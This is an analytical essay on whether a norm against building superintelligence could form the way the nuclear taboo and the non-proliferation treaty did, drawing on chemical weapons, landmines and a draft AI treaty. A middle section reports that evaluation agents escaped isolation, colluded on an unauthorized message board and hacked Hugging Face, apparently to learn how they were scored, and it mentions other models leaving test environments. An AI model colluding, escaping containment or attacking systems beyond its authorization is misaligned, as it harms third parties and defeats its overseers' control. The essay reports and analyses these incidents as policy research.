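The pressure affected both public opinion and policy. In the mid-1950s polls began to show that most Americans opposed using nuclear weapons first, well before most of their leaders considered ruling out first use. In August 1958 Eisenhower told advocates of testing that the new bombs were not "as powerful as is world opinion today". The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing that year and banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963.

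Tannenwald calls her second pathway normative power politics, in which a state attacks the legitimacy of weapons that give its rival an advantage. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council launched the Stockholm petition to ban the bomb, which she says 500 million people signed. The Soviet Union had larger conventional forces than the United States and depended less on nuclear weapons, so a ban on their use would have weakened it less. Chinese leaders joined the campaign because they hoped to discourage the United States from using nuclear weapons in Korea. The campaign was propaganda, as Washington said, but it was effective because Western activists and developing countries were making similar arguments for their own reasons.

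Similar suspicions have already appeared over AI. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* (September 2026) compares China's response to recent calls for an AI slowdown with the Soviet response to the Baruch Plan, since both countries saw an attempt to lock in an American lead. A self-interested campaign can still help create a norm if enough other people believe in it.

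Individual leaders also mattered. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Truman received reports and photographs of the bomb's effects and ordered a halt to further atomic attacks. He told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible". In 1946 he put the bombs in civilian custody, against the military's wishes. In the 1960s McNamara and Rusk stopped small nuclear weapons from being developed and had electronic locks fitted to prevent unauthorized launches. Tannenwald thinks that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all.

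The last pathway is repetition. American presidents did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 or in the Taiwan Strait crises. Their reasons varied and included a shortage of bombs, but repeated non-use became a convention that people eventually came to see as an obligation. After Korea, the Joint Chiefs of Staff worried about the precedent and asked for a clearer decision on whether they could use nuclear weapons in the next war.

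Truman's horror came directly from the bombings, and the fallout campaign drew on them because they had shown what radiation does to people. Soviet propaganda and the habit of non-use might have worked against a weapon that nobody had dropped on a city, as long as people believed it would do what its makers claimed. So the bombings contributed to the taboo but were not enough to create it. We can't tell from a single history whether they were necessary.

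### Fear and near-misses

On a rival account, governments accepted limits because they were frightened. Once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities, each side had a selfish reason to want nuclear weapons to go unused. Homeland Security News Wire makes a related argument in the AI debate, that states began to cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons only after a series of accidents and close calls. They set up the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, and the NPT took effect in 1970.

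The Cuban missile crisis is the best example of how a near-miss with very few deaths can have some of the effects that people usually expect of a catastrophe. A 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval Politika published in Russian, describes how close the two sides came to nuclear war in October 1962. American planners prepared to invade Cuba without knowing the full extent of the Soviet nuclear presence there, and a Soviet submarine almost fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. The superpowers then set up a hotline, and arms control agreements followed.

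Tannenwald replies that the stalemate between the superpowers came too late to be the origin of the taboo. It became a factor only in the 1960s, when a tentative taboo already existed and the American attempt to make nuclear weapons ordinary had already failed. Her chronology counts against military stalemate as the origin, but less against fear in general, because the Soviet Union had possessed the bomb since 1949 and fear of nuclear war helped bring protesters onto the streets in the 1950s. In a 2010 interview, Tannenwald herself listed the risks of escalation among the main causes of the taboo and said that morality and self-interest had converged.

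The fear account is hard to apply to AI. When the Soviet Union caught up, starting a nuclear war became suicidal for the United States. But if China caught up with the United States in AI, that alone would not make a bid for superintelligence suicidal. The race would be closer, and both sides might hurry. Catching up would encourage restraint only if each government believed that it could lose control of its own system, or that its rival would attack rather than let it win.

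### Does AI need its own Hiroshima?

The argument that such a norm needs a catastrophe is that governments will accept costly limits on a useful technology only under sustained public pressure, which the public will not apply while the danger is abstract. According to Minval Politika's translation of the *Foreign Affairs* essay, AI has not yet had a defining moment in which fear turns into political action. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian report on the essay, names Hiroshima and Nagasaki as the kind of event that is missing. The essay doesn't recommend waiting for one. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

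Waiting for a catastrophe would be a bad plan even if a norm against bids for superintelligence did require one. The world could learn from Hiroshima because nearly all of the world's people survived the bombing. If a superintelligence escaped human control and killed or permanently disempowered everyone, nobody could establish a norm afterwards. To produce a norm, a catastrophe would have to be large enough to frighten governments but small enough to leave them in charge, and nobody can control how large an accident will be.

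A survivable disaster would also probably involve a weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. The crew that bombed Hiroshima meant to destroy the city, and the bomb worked as designed, so anyone who was horrified could condemn the act. If an AI system shut down a power grid by mistake, engineers would look for the fault and regulators would ask for better testing. That might be sensible for that system, but treating the disaster as an engineering failure would not challenge the ambition to build superintelligence.

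Deliberate misuse would raise a different problem of blame. Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that much of the harm from a released AI model would come later, when other people used it maliciously. If terrorists used a model to make a biological weapon, the public would direct much of its anger at the terrorists, and the company that released the model could condemn the attack along with everyone else.

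Some of the harm may also come too gradually to provide a defining moment. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, compares AI's dangers to nuclear winter rather than nuclear war, and calls the comparison with a sudden nuclear attack misleadingly simple. The campaign against nuclear fallout gives some reason for hope, since strontium-90 also built up in milk gradually and invisibly. But scientists could measure it, trace its source and explain what it did to the body. Campaigners against bids for superintelligence would need to point to an equally concrete harm.

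Finally, a catastrophe can make governments want the technology that caused it. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a committee with sweeping powers to build a Soviet bomb. The bombings may eventually have strengthened the norm against using nuclear weapons, but they immediately accelerated the Soviet effort to acquire them. A disaster that demonstrated the power of AI could likewise accelerate bids for superintelligence, particularly if a government thought it could avoid the mistake its rival had made.

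### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 partly tests these arguments. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from the evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI says in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that on 20 July it found its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

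METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

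This is alarming to people who worry about loss of control, because hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that no human had ordered, and the company that ran them took about a week to realize it. But the direct victim was a company. Nobody died, there were no photographs, and few people outside the industry had any reason to notice. Even Castle Bravo, which did far less harm than Hiroshima, left a fishing crew with burns and a named man dead.

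The attack is also easy to interpret as a software fault. It happened during a hacking test, the agents' motive was apparently mundane, and the obvious remedy is to isolate them properly next time. Someone could accept all of METR's findings and conclude only that OpenAI should run its tests more carefully. People would then disapprove of poor security, which every AI company can promise to improve, rather than of bids for superintelligence.

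Homeland Security News Wire reports that news emerged on 23 September of an OpenAI model hacking into Medicare, the Australian government's healthcare portal. It says that such incidents have contributed to new warnings about AI and that there are now calls for national regulation. The *Foreign Affairs* essay, in Minval Politika's version, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported models leaving their test environments, but says that the incidents have caused no large-scale harm and are unlikely to sustain political pressure on their own.

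That seems right as far as it goes, but the same forecast about Hiroshima would have been equally good in 1946. Public pressure came later, after campaigners connected the bomb to a danger people feared for themselves and their children. The Hugging Face attack could become important in the same way if later events make it look like an early warning. So far it resembles a rather obscure near-miss, since even specialists disagree about what it could have led to.

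### Bans that came first

States have occasionally banned weapons before a catastrophe, and the clearest example is blinding lasers. In October 1995, states meeting in Vienna adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Several countries had worked on such weapons, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale, but no army had made them a normal part of warfare. The International Committee of the Red Cross had been bringing together doctors, lawyers and military experts to discuss them since 1989. Because blindness was already familiar, it could describe the harm without waiting for a war. The United States had resisted a ban but announced a policy against these weapons a few weeks before states adopted the protocol.

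The ban required armies to give up very little. They kept the lasers they valued most, including those for measuring distance, guiding bombs and disabling enemy sensors. The protocol does not cover blindness that results incidentally from legitimate military uses of lasers, and it has no inspection system. Soldiers already had many other ways to stop an enemy, and every army wanted to protect its own soldiers from being blinded. No large industry depended on blinding weapons, and no government thought it needed them to survive.

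Bids for superintelligence are the opposite in almost all these respects. Companies have invested enormous sums in more capable AI, and governments may believe that the winner will dominate the loser. Campaigners could copy the protocol's design by seeking to ban only systems meant to be superintelligent. But a developer of general AI can usually say that it is building a better assistant or scientist, whereas a laser built to damage eyes has a recognizable purpose. The laser ban shows that a catastrophe isn't always necessary, but it is weak evidence that states will give up something they badly want.

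An existing stigma can also spread to new objects without further deaths. In the late 1970s, protests helped persuade President Carter not to deploy the neutron bomb, which released more radiation and less blast than other nuclear weapons. Tannenwald finds the reaction hard to explain without the taboo, because the bomb was hardly less humane than the warheads already in the arsenal. People feared that it would make nuclear weapons seem more usable. The United States had earlier given up nuclear explosions for industrial work such as excavation, partly because officials did not want the world to get used to them.

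In June 1945 the atomic scientists' Franck report suggested that public disapproval might make the bomb as unusable as poison gas. AI campaigners now make a similar comparison with nuclear weapons. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. CISAC warns that this comparison may reproduce the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It may also be a poor substitute for a stigma specific to AI, because people know what a nuclear explosion looks like but have no similar image of an AI catastrophe.

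### Knowing about Hiroshima without feeling it

If horror is an important part of the taboo, information about the bomb may not be enough to create one. *AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, bears on this indirectly. Payne had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

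Payne found that the taboo was "no impediment to nuclear escalation". Strategic nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure. At most, they reduced the violence. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 percent of the time, but that figure is the share of games with tactical nuclear use, not the share of turns. The article also argues that fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts policymakers from more realistic threats.

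The models' training data presumably included a good deal of human writing about Hiroshima. In earlier work, Payne argued that AI lacks the bodily and emotional basis of human judgment about war, for better and for worse. On that view, the models could describe the taboo without feeling the dread that helps to enforce it. This explanation is plausible, but the games can't establish it. No people played them for comparison, and the models may have escalated simply because they were playing a competitive game in which nobody would die.

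Studies of human beings provide better evidence about emotion. Koch and Wells, for example, found that vivid descriptions of a nuclear blast reduced support for using the bomb. Survivors' testimony may have worked similarly, by making people imagine the explosion from the ground. Nobody can give such testimony about superintelligence, so campaigners will have to rely on forecasts, fiction and incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

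## The norm against acquiring nuclear weapons

Campaigners who have no catastrophe to point to can draw on another nuclear precedent. Almost every state has promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and most have kept that promise even though no nuclear weapon has been used in war since 1945. This norm is also a closer model for a norm against bids for superintelligence than the taboo on using nuclear weapons is.

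### Whether building is the dangerous act

The analogy with the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons depends on the claim that completing an uncontrollable system is itself the dangerous act. Browne thinks building one would hand control of the most powerful weapon in history "to the weapon itself".

A rule that applied only to using a superintelligence would probably come too late. A trained AI model is a computer file that does nothing until someone runs it, so a company could in principle build a superintelligence and leave it on a disk. In practice, developers run a model to find out what it can do, and much of modern training consists of letting the model attempt tasks and rewarding success. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test. A superintelligence could escape in the same way before its makers had chosen to use it for anything.

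A government controls the bombs it owns, so it loses something by giving one up, whereas a government that thought nobody could control a superintelligence would have little reason to build one. The history of non-proliferation is therefore mostly useful for dealing with governments that expect to control a superintelligence and gain a military advantage from it.

The number of states that have nuclear weapons is a better measure of the norm against acquiring them than whether anyone has used them in conflict. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* answers doubts about a treaty by recalling that people once doubted nuclear non-proliferation too, and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since. But forty states could have acquired the bomb without any of them using it.

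### The bargain and the count

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine: Russia, the United States, France, Britain, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute list in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The gap between Kennedy's numbers and the real one shows that the spread of the bomb was not inevitable, but it can't prove that any particular policy worked, because he was warning about what might happen if governments did nothing.

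Under the NPT, the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep theirs but must not help others get one. All other members promise not to build or obtain nuclear weapons. In return, they keep the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and every member, including the five, promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Many other members call this bargain unequal because the five still have thousands of warheads.

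Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that treaty members without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to acquire them. Each state declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. The inspectors compare these declarations with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb (8 kilograms of plutonium, by the agency's estimate) before a state could turn it into a weapon. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a secret programme alongside the facilities they were inspecting. Since 1997, the agency has offered states an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider powers to look for undeclared nuclear work.

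### Why most states stayed out

Roughly thirty states have explored nuclear weapons at some time, and most of them turned back. Political scientists disagree about why.

Maria Rost Rublee, in *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), gives the norm much of the credit for nuclear restraint. She thinks the NPT changed what leaders believed a respectable modern state needed. Some came to think they were better off without the bomb, while others feared disapproval or wanted to resemble states they admired. Jacques Hymans also stresses identity in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), but he thinks the treaty mattered much less. In his view, few leaders have ever wanted the bomb, and those few both intensely feared a rival and took great pride in their nation's ability to stand up to it. If he is right, norms aren't needed to explain most restraint.

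Other accounts explain restraint by material interests. West Germany and Japan had American protection, so they had less need of their own nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that the threat of American sanctions has also deterred states that depend on the United States from seeking them. Those states give in before sanctions are imposed, so the sanctions we observe are against the most determined governments and seem ineffective. Etel Solingen, in *Nuclear Logics* (2007), explains nuclear choices by who keeps a government in power. Governments whose supporters live by trade and foreign investment avoid the bomb because it would frighten their partners, while those that depend on protected industries and the army have less to lose.

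Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons is a good example of the norm. Its military began nuclear research in 1945, and by the mid-1950s its supreme commander wanted small nuclear weapons to repel a Soviet invasion. The governing Social Democrats were split, and the party's women's organization strongly opposed the weapons. Opponents said a bomb would make Sweden a target, and public opinion turned against building one. The government put off a decision, wound the programme down in the 1960s and signed the NPT in 1968.

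Sweden turned away from the bomb before the treaty existed, so the treaty cannot have been the cause, although the campaign against nuclear testing may have been. Sweden also had material reasons not to build one. The air force wanted the money for aircraft, and the United States offered cheap reactor fuel on condition that Sweden used it peacefully. Sweden had no formal guarantee from Washington, but a government commission reported in 1994 that the country had secretly prepared to receive Western help in a war. Solingen's account explains less, because Sweden was already a trading nation when it was considering the bomb.

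South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them around 1990, joined the NPT in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993. President F. W. de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation, which fits both Rublee's and Solingen's explanations. But Cuban troops were also leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending, so the bombs had lost most of their military purpose. Some observers suspect that the white government did not want a black-majority government to inherit them. Because all these motives favoured disarmament at the same time, nobody can say how much the norm contributed, though it did give South Africa a recognized way to regain respectability.

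In North Korea every form of restraint failed. It joined the NPT in 1985, and in the early 1990s inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium accounts. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme for some years, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Solingen's theory fits the case well, since the regime depended on the army and traded little. So does Miller's, because a government with few ties to the United States had little to fear from losing them. The case counts somewhat against Rublee's theory but doesn't refute it, because a norm that works through reputation will have little effect on rulers who don't care about theirs.

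These cases suggest that a non-acquisition norm works best on a government that has other ways to feel safe and a reason to want approval. That is discouraging for superintelligence, because no ally could offer the United States or China the kind of protection West Germany had. Solingen's mechanism might even have the opposite effect, because governments that depend on investment and growth are likely to be the most eager for advanced AI.

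The NPT also mainly restrained states that were behind, with the support of those ahead. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a work reviewed by Hatz, conclude that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in keeping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. A norm against bids for superintelligence would instead have to restrain those in the lead first.

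### The treaty in 2026

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document. They last succeeded in 2010, according to Jiji Press's *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). At the 2026 conference in New York, diplomats from 130 states negotiated for four weeks. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that they had not reached consensus on the eight-page draft.

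The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that, among the disputes, Viet singled out the one over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the association that the United States had insisted on keeping criticism of Iran. Iran refused to accept it, and objected that negotiators had removed a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities. Geo News reports that negotiators had also dropped any expression of concern about North Korea's weapons, along with a direct call for talks to replace New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which expired in February.

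Viet called a third consecutive failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026) describes a narrower problem in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*. A single regional issue deadlocked the conference, as others had in 2015 and 2022, and he thinks review conferences should not focus on such issues.

Goodman's description is the better guide to the norm itself. Members still expressed general support for the treaty, and Iran objected to criticism of its conduct without claiming a right to the bomb. Finnemore and Sikkink look for this sort of evidence, because a government that has to defend its record is acknowledging the standard. But the norm will be harder to enforce if members can't agree on how to deal with suspected violations. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on...*, found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation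 and peaceful uses.

A more serious threat to the norm may come from states that have so far kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In January 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said his country might build its own if the threat from North Korea grew, and polls have repeatedly found that around 70 percent of South Koreans support the idea. In March 2025 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should pursue the most modern military options, including those related to nuclear weapons. Both countries rely on American protection, and their interest in nuclear weapons has grown along with doubts about that protection. This suggests that American protection accounts for some of the restraint that people attribute to the norm. The norm still had some force, since South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT three months after Yoon's remark.

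### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed attempt to apply this model to AI is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a complete draft treaty with a commentary on each article. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organization that has warned about superintelligence for many years.

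The draft bars members from developing or deploying superintelligence, trying to do so, or permitting activities that materially advance towards it. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that, so the draft treats anyone who exceeds its limits on training without permission as trying to build superintelligence. A company could no longer escape blame by saying it only meant to build a better assistant.

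The limits mainly concern computer chips. Members would have 120 days to move any group of AI chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to declared, continuously monitored sites. Inspectors would track new AI chips from the factory onwards. The draft bans training runs above a fixed amount of computation, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve medium-sized ones. It also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train.

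India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so they broke no promise under it when they acquired nuclear weapons. Under the draft agreement, staying outside would not leave a state free to pursue superintelligence. Members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or chip-making equipment, and could follow this with sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or attack a project, and the other members would agree not to retaliate if the action was necessary and proportionate.

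Scher and colleagues model their preamble on the NPT's and borrow several of its devices, but they change the terms considerably:

| | NPT | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must abstain | Everyone except five recognized nuclear states | Everyone |
| What inspectors mainly track | Nuclear material | AI chips and their use |
| What members may keep | Peaceful nuclear energy | Existing AI and AI for specific applications |
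| Notice to withdraw | Three months | Twelve months, during which the state gives up or disables its large chip clusters |
| Review conference | Every five years | Every three years |

Requiring everyone to abstain removes the NPT's most obvious inequality, though only the United States and China would sit on the original executive council, each with a veto. The strict withdrawal terms are a response to North Korea, which left the NPT and kept its programme despite sanctions.

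The draft also has to meet a much higher standard than the NPT, which most people consider a success even though four states outside it now have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence, built by anyone anywhere, could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. If they are right, an AI treaty that did only as well as the NPT would be a disaster. They say their precedents show that such mechanisms are feasible but not that they would work for AI, and that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist.

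### How well the nuclear model fits

The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. Copies of an AI model are much harder to find than physical facilities, so under the draft inspectors would monitor the chips needed to train a model. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with around 10,000 advanced chips, but that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

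This is a reasonable substitute until someone builds the forbidden system, after which it is much less useful. Inspectors could check South Africa's disarmament by comparing its remaining uranium with its production records, but a state that claimed to have deleted a dangerous model could not prove it had kept no copy.

Better algorithms would also weaken inspections. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10,000 chips to train now would take about 120 in four years. They therefore want to restrict research as well. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them. The NPT contains no comparable ban on research, and a norm against pursuing certain research questions as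 well as building certain systems would restrict scientists more than the nuclear norm did.

Peaceful and military uses are hard to separate even for nuclear technology. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations, usually to below 5 percent, or for bombs, to about 90 percent. But inspectors can measure the enrichment. AI has no equivalent measurement, and Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that it is hard to verify which systems are benign. It is easier to tell whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one, because with 2025 methods training needs much faster connections between chips.

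The draft therefore relies largely on the distinction between existing AI and new, more capable AI. Inspectors could probably enforce that distinction, but it makes joining less attractive than joining the NPT, whose members could expect more and better reactors. Members of this agreement could keep their chatbots and develop AI for medicine or driving, but they would have to forgo most improvements in general AI, for decades if necessary.

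A state can also pursue some of its nuclear ambitions without breaking the NPT. Japan has tonnes of separated plutonium and the expertise to build a bomb fairly quickly, yet it remains a member in good standing. Governments that want insurance can stop there, and rivals can see that they have not gone further. No one knows where the equivalent point lies in AI, because developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. A system just short of superintelligence might also be good enough at AI research to develop superintelligence itself. Scher and colleagues would therefore stop development well before that point. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable of advancing superintelligence much by themselves. If that changes, inspectors will have to monitor what chips are running as well as what they are training, which is much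 harder.

### The case against non-proliferation for AI

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reject this approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread gradually and remain under human control, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They think the knowledge needed to build capable models is already too widespread to contain, and that a government can easily afford to train them. They also argue that restrictions would leave power with a few companies and that criminals would ignore licensing rules.

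In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan note that enriched uranium was a physical bottleneck that was hard to get around, and they see no equivalent for AI. Rivals can match the best models within months, so governments would need ever more intrusive controls to maintain a lead. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, the controls would fail all at once and society would have few other defences. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means making society better at withstanding harm wherever it comes from. For example, instead of restricting models that might help someone make a biological weapon, governments could improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

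Scher and colleagues see a bottleneck in the production of AI chips. They say that Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies an essential machine for making them. China's growing chip industry weakens this argument but does not yet refute it. Scher and colleagues also doubt that defences would be enough, because some attacks may be much cheaper to carry out than to stop, and because attackers may have an advantage until defenders catch up.

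The point about rivals catching up within months is a strong argument against export controls, because the leader keeps advancing and others copy it. It is a weaker argument against a joint halt, which would leave no new advances to copy. The point about cheaper training is a strong argument against both. Scher and colleagues accept it, which is why they would restrict research, but Kapoor and Narayanan would see such a restriction as proof that non-proliferation leads to excessive state control. Both could be right, in which case an effective treaty would have to limit free inquiry.

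Their deeper disagreement is about what AI will become. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that if future AI is superintelligent, non-proliferation is appealing and "possibly even" necessary. They worry mostly about people misusing AI, and resilience is a sensible response to that threat. Resilience would help much less against a system that could outwit the people running the defences. Someone who thinks such a system is possible has good reason to reject their conclusion, but a treaty would still be just as hard to enforce.

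Fear of AI does not always lead to support for restraint. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects the claim that AI is like earlier technologies but suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy anyway. It argues that because AI is so powerful, the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. Sweden's generals wanted nuclear weapons for a similar reason, but lost the argument to people who thought the country would be safer without them.

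## Rare acts and everyday technology

Sweden could give up its nuclear weapons program without changing anyone's daily life. But more than a billion people already use AI, including most of its critics, so a stigma on bids for superintelligence has to single out that one activity rather than the technology as a whole.

A taboo is harder to establish against a familiar technology. The rules of war forbid soldiers to use riot-control gas or expanding bullets against enemy troops. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) doubt that breaking either rule would upset many Americans, because governments can legally use the gas on civilians and large shops sell the bullets.

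A stigma is easier to maintain when the act has four properties:

1. It has a bright line.
2. The public can see the act or the harm it does.
3. Observers know who did it.
4. Abstaining costs little.

Rarity helps keep the line around an act bright and its victims visible, because people argue about the boundaries of things they see every day and get used to the harm. If nearly everyone does something, hardly anyone is left to object. But an act may be rare because of a stigma, so it is better to ask whether these properties were present before a norm succeeded or failed.

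### Chemical weapons

Richard Price credits the taboo on chemical weapons to a history that began in 1899, when a conference at The Hague banned shells designed to spread poisonous gas, before any army had used them. Armies then used gas on a huge scale in the First World War, and governments banned it again in 1925. BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, an American history programme that interviewed Price, describes the norm as a dotted line in 1900 that had become a solid red one by 2000. Over the century, the public got used to pictures of civilians killed by bombs but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas. The longer armies left gas unused, the more people believed that nobody should use it. In *The development of the norm against the use of poison*, Moon (2008) traces the norm to an older taboo on poison, which military manuals treated as a mark of criminals rather than soldiers.

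Gas was fairly easy to give up, since it drifts with the wind, masks protect against it, and explosives can do most of the same jobs. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that fear of retaliation can't by itself explain why states held back. Their argument leaves open how much restraint a taboo can produce when a weapon looks very useful. In 1945 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, proposed using gas against the Japanese. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, explains this as a conflict between norms. A leader may become ready to break a taboo if it clashes with another obligation he takes seriously, such as protecting his soldiers.

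In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, testing the norm against chemical weapons. Syria's civil war had already killed more than 100,000 people, but *The World's Red Line* (Price, 2013) observes that those deaths had not provoked the reaction abroad that gas did. In a Duck of Minerva blog post that October, Price (2013) argued that the attack was reinforcing the taboo. Both sides denied using gas, many governments condemned its use, and Syria joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons.

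This was a reasonable judgement in October 2013, but the attacks continued. International investigators concluded that the Syrian government was responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Syria denied it, and Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. Few governments disputed that sarin had killed people there, which clearly broke the taboo, but governments argued for months about who had released it.

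Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s is a more awkward case, because there was little doubt about what happened or who did it. Iraq used gas against Iranian troops for years, and in 1988 it killed thousands of Kurds with gas at Halabja. The United States favored Iraq in its war with Iran and, as Price points out, played down the attacks. None of the four properties helps if powerful observers recognize a violation and choose not to condemn it.

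### Submarines, bombers, mines and malware

Under a clear rule in a 1936 protocol, a submarine could not normally sink a merchant ship until the crew and passengers were safe. Sinkings were visible because survivors described them, and usually only one enemy navy could have been responsible. Germany accepted the protocol but soon broke it in the Second World War. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main protection, and both Britain and Japan depended on imports by sea, so a navy that held back might have lost the war. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the protocol but did not increase his sentence for it, partly because the British and American navies had done much the same.

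The limits on bombing cities were much vaguer. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians, but by 1945 the Allies were burning whole cities. Cities contain factories and railways, and bombers often missed them. A British study in 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who thought they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Observers on the ground couldn't tell a deliberate attack on homes from a failed attack on a factory, and each government could describe its own raids as reprisals.

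The political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared submarine warfare, bombing and gas in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995). He attributes the different outcomes mainly to military culture, arguing that armed forces respected the limits that suited how they already wanted to fight. The German army planned for fast offensives and had little use for gas, while the navy's submariners had prepared to sink merchant ships. If he is right, restraint depends on how much officers believe a limit would hurt them militarily, which may differ from how much it actually would.

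Landmines are an exception to this pattern. A mine may explode years after a soldier buried it, and nobody may find out which army he belonged to. Mines were also cheap and very common, yet campaigners stigmatized them within a few years. Because the act of laying a mine was hidden, they showed people the harm instead, especially in photographs of amputees. They also asked states to give up mines entirely, because it is easier to establish whether a government owns mines than to trace one that has already exploded. Most states sacrificed little by agreeing, but in 2025 five members that felt threatened by Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) gave notice that they were leaving the Ottawa treaty.

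Cyber operations usually have none of the four properties. Spying and sabotage often begin with the same break-in, the victim may not notice it, and attackers route their work through other people's computers. The NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and did billions of dollars of damage, but the American and British governments did not formally blame Russia until February 2018. Intelligence agencies break into foreign computers all the time, and few governments would want them to stop. Allison and colleagues note that no international law bans cyber weapons and that lawyers disagree about when a cyber operation is an act of war.

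| Practice | Bright line | Visible harm | Known author | Low cost of abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Mostly | Yes | Sometimes disputed | Usually | Strong norm, some violations |
| Unrestricted submarine warfare | Yes | Yes | Usually | No | Norm collapsed in wartime |
| City bombing | No | Yes | Usually | No | Norm collapsed in wartime |
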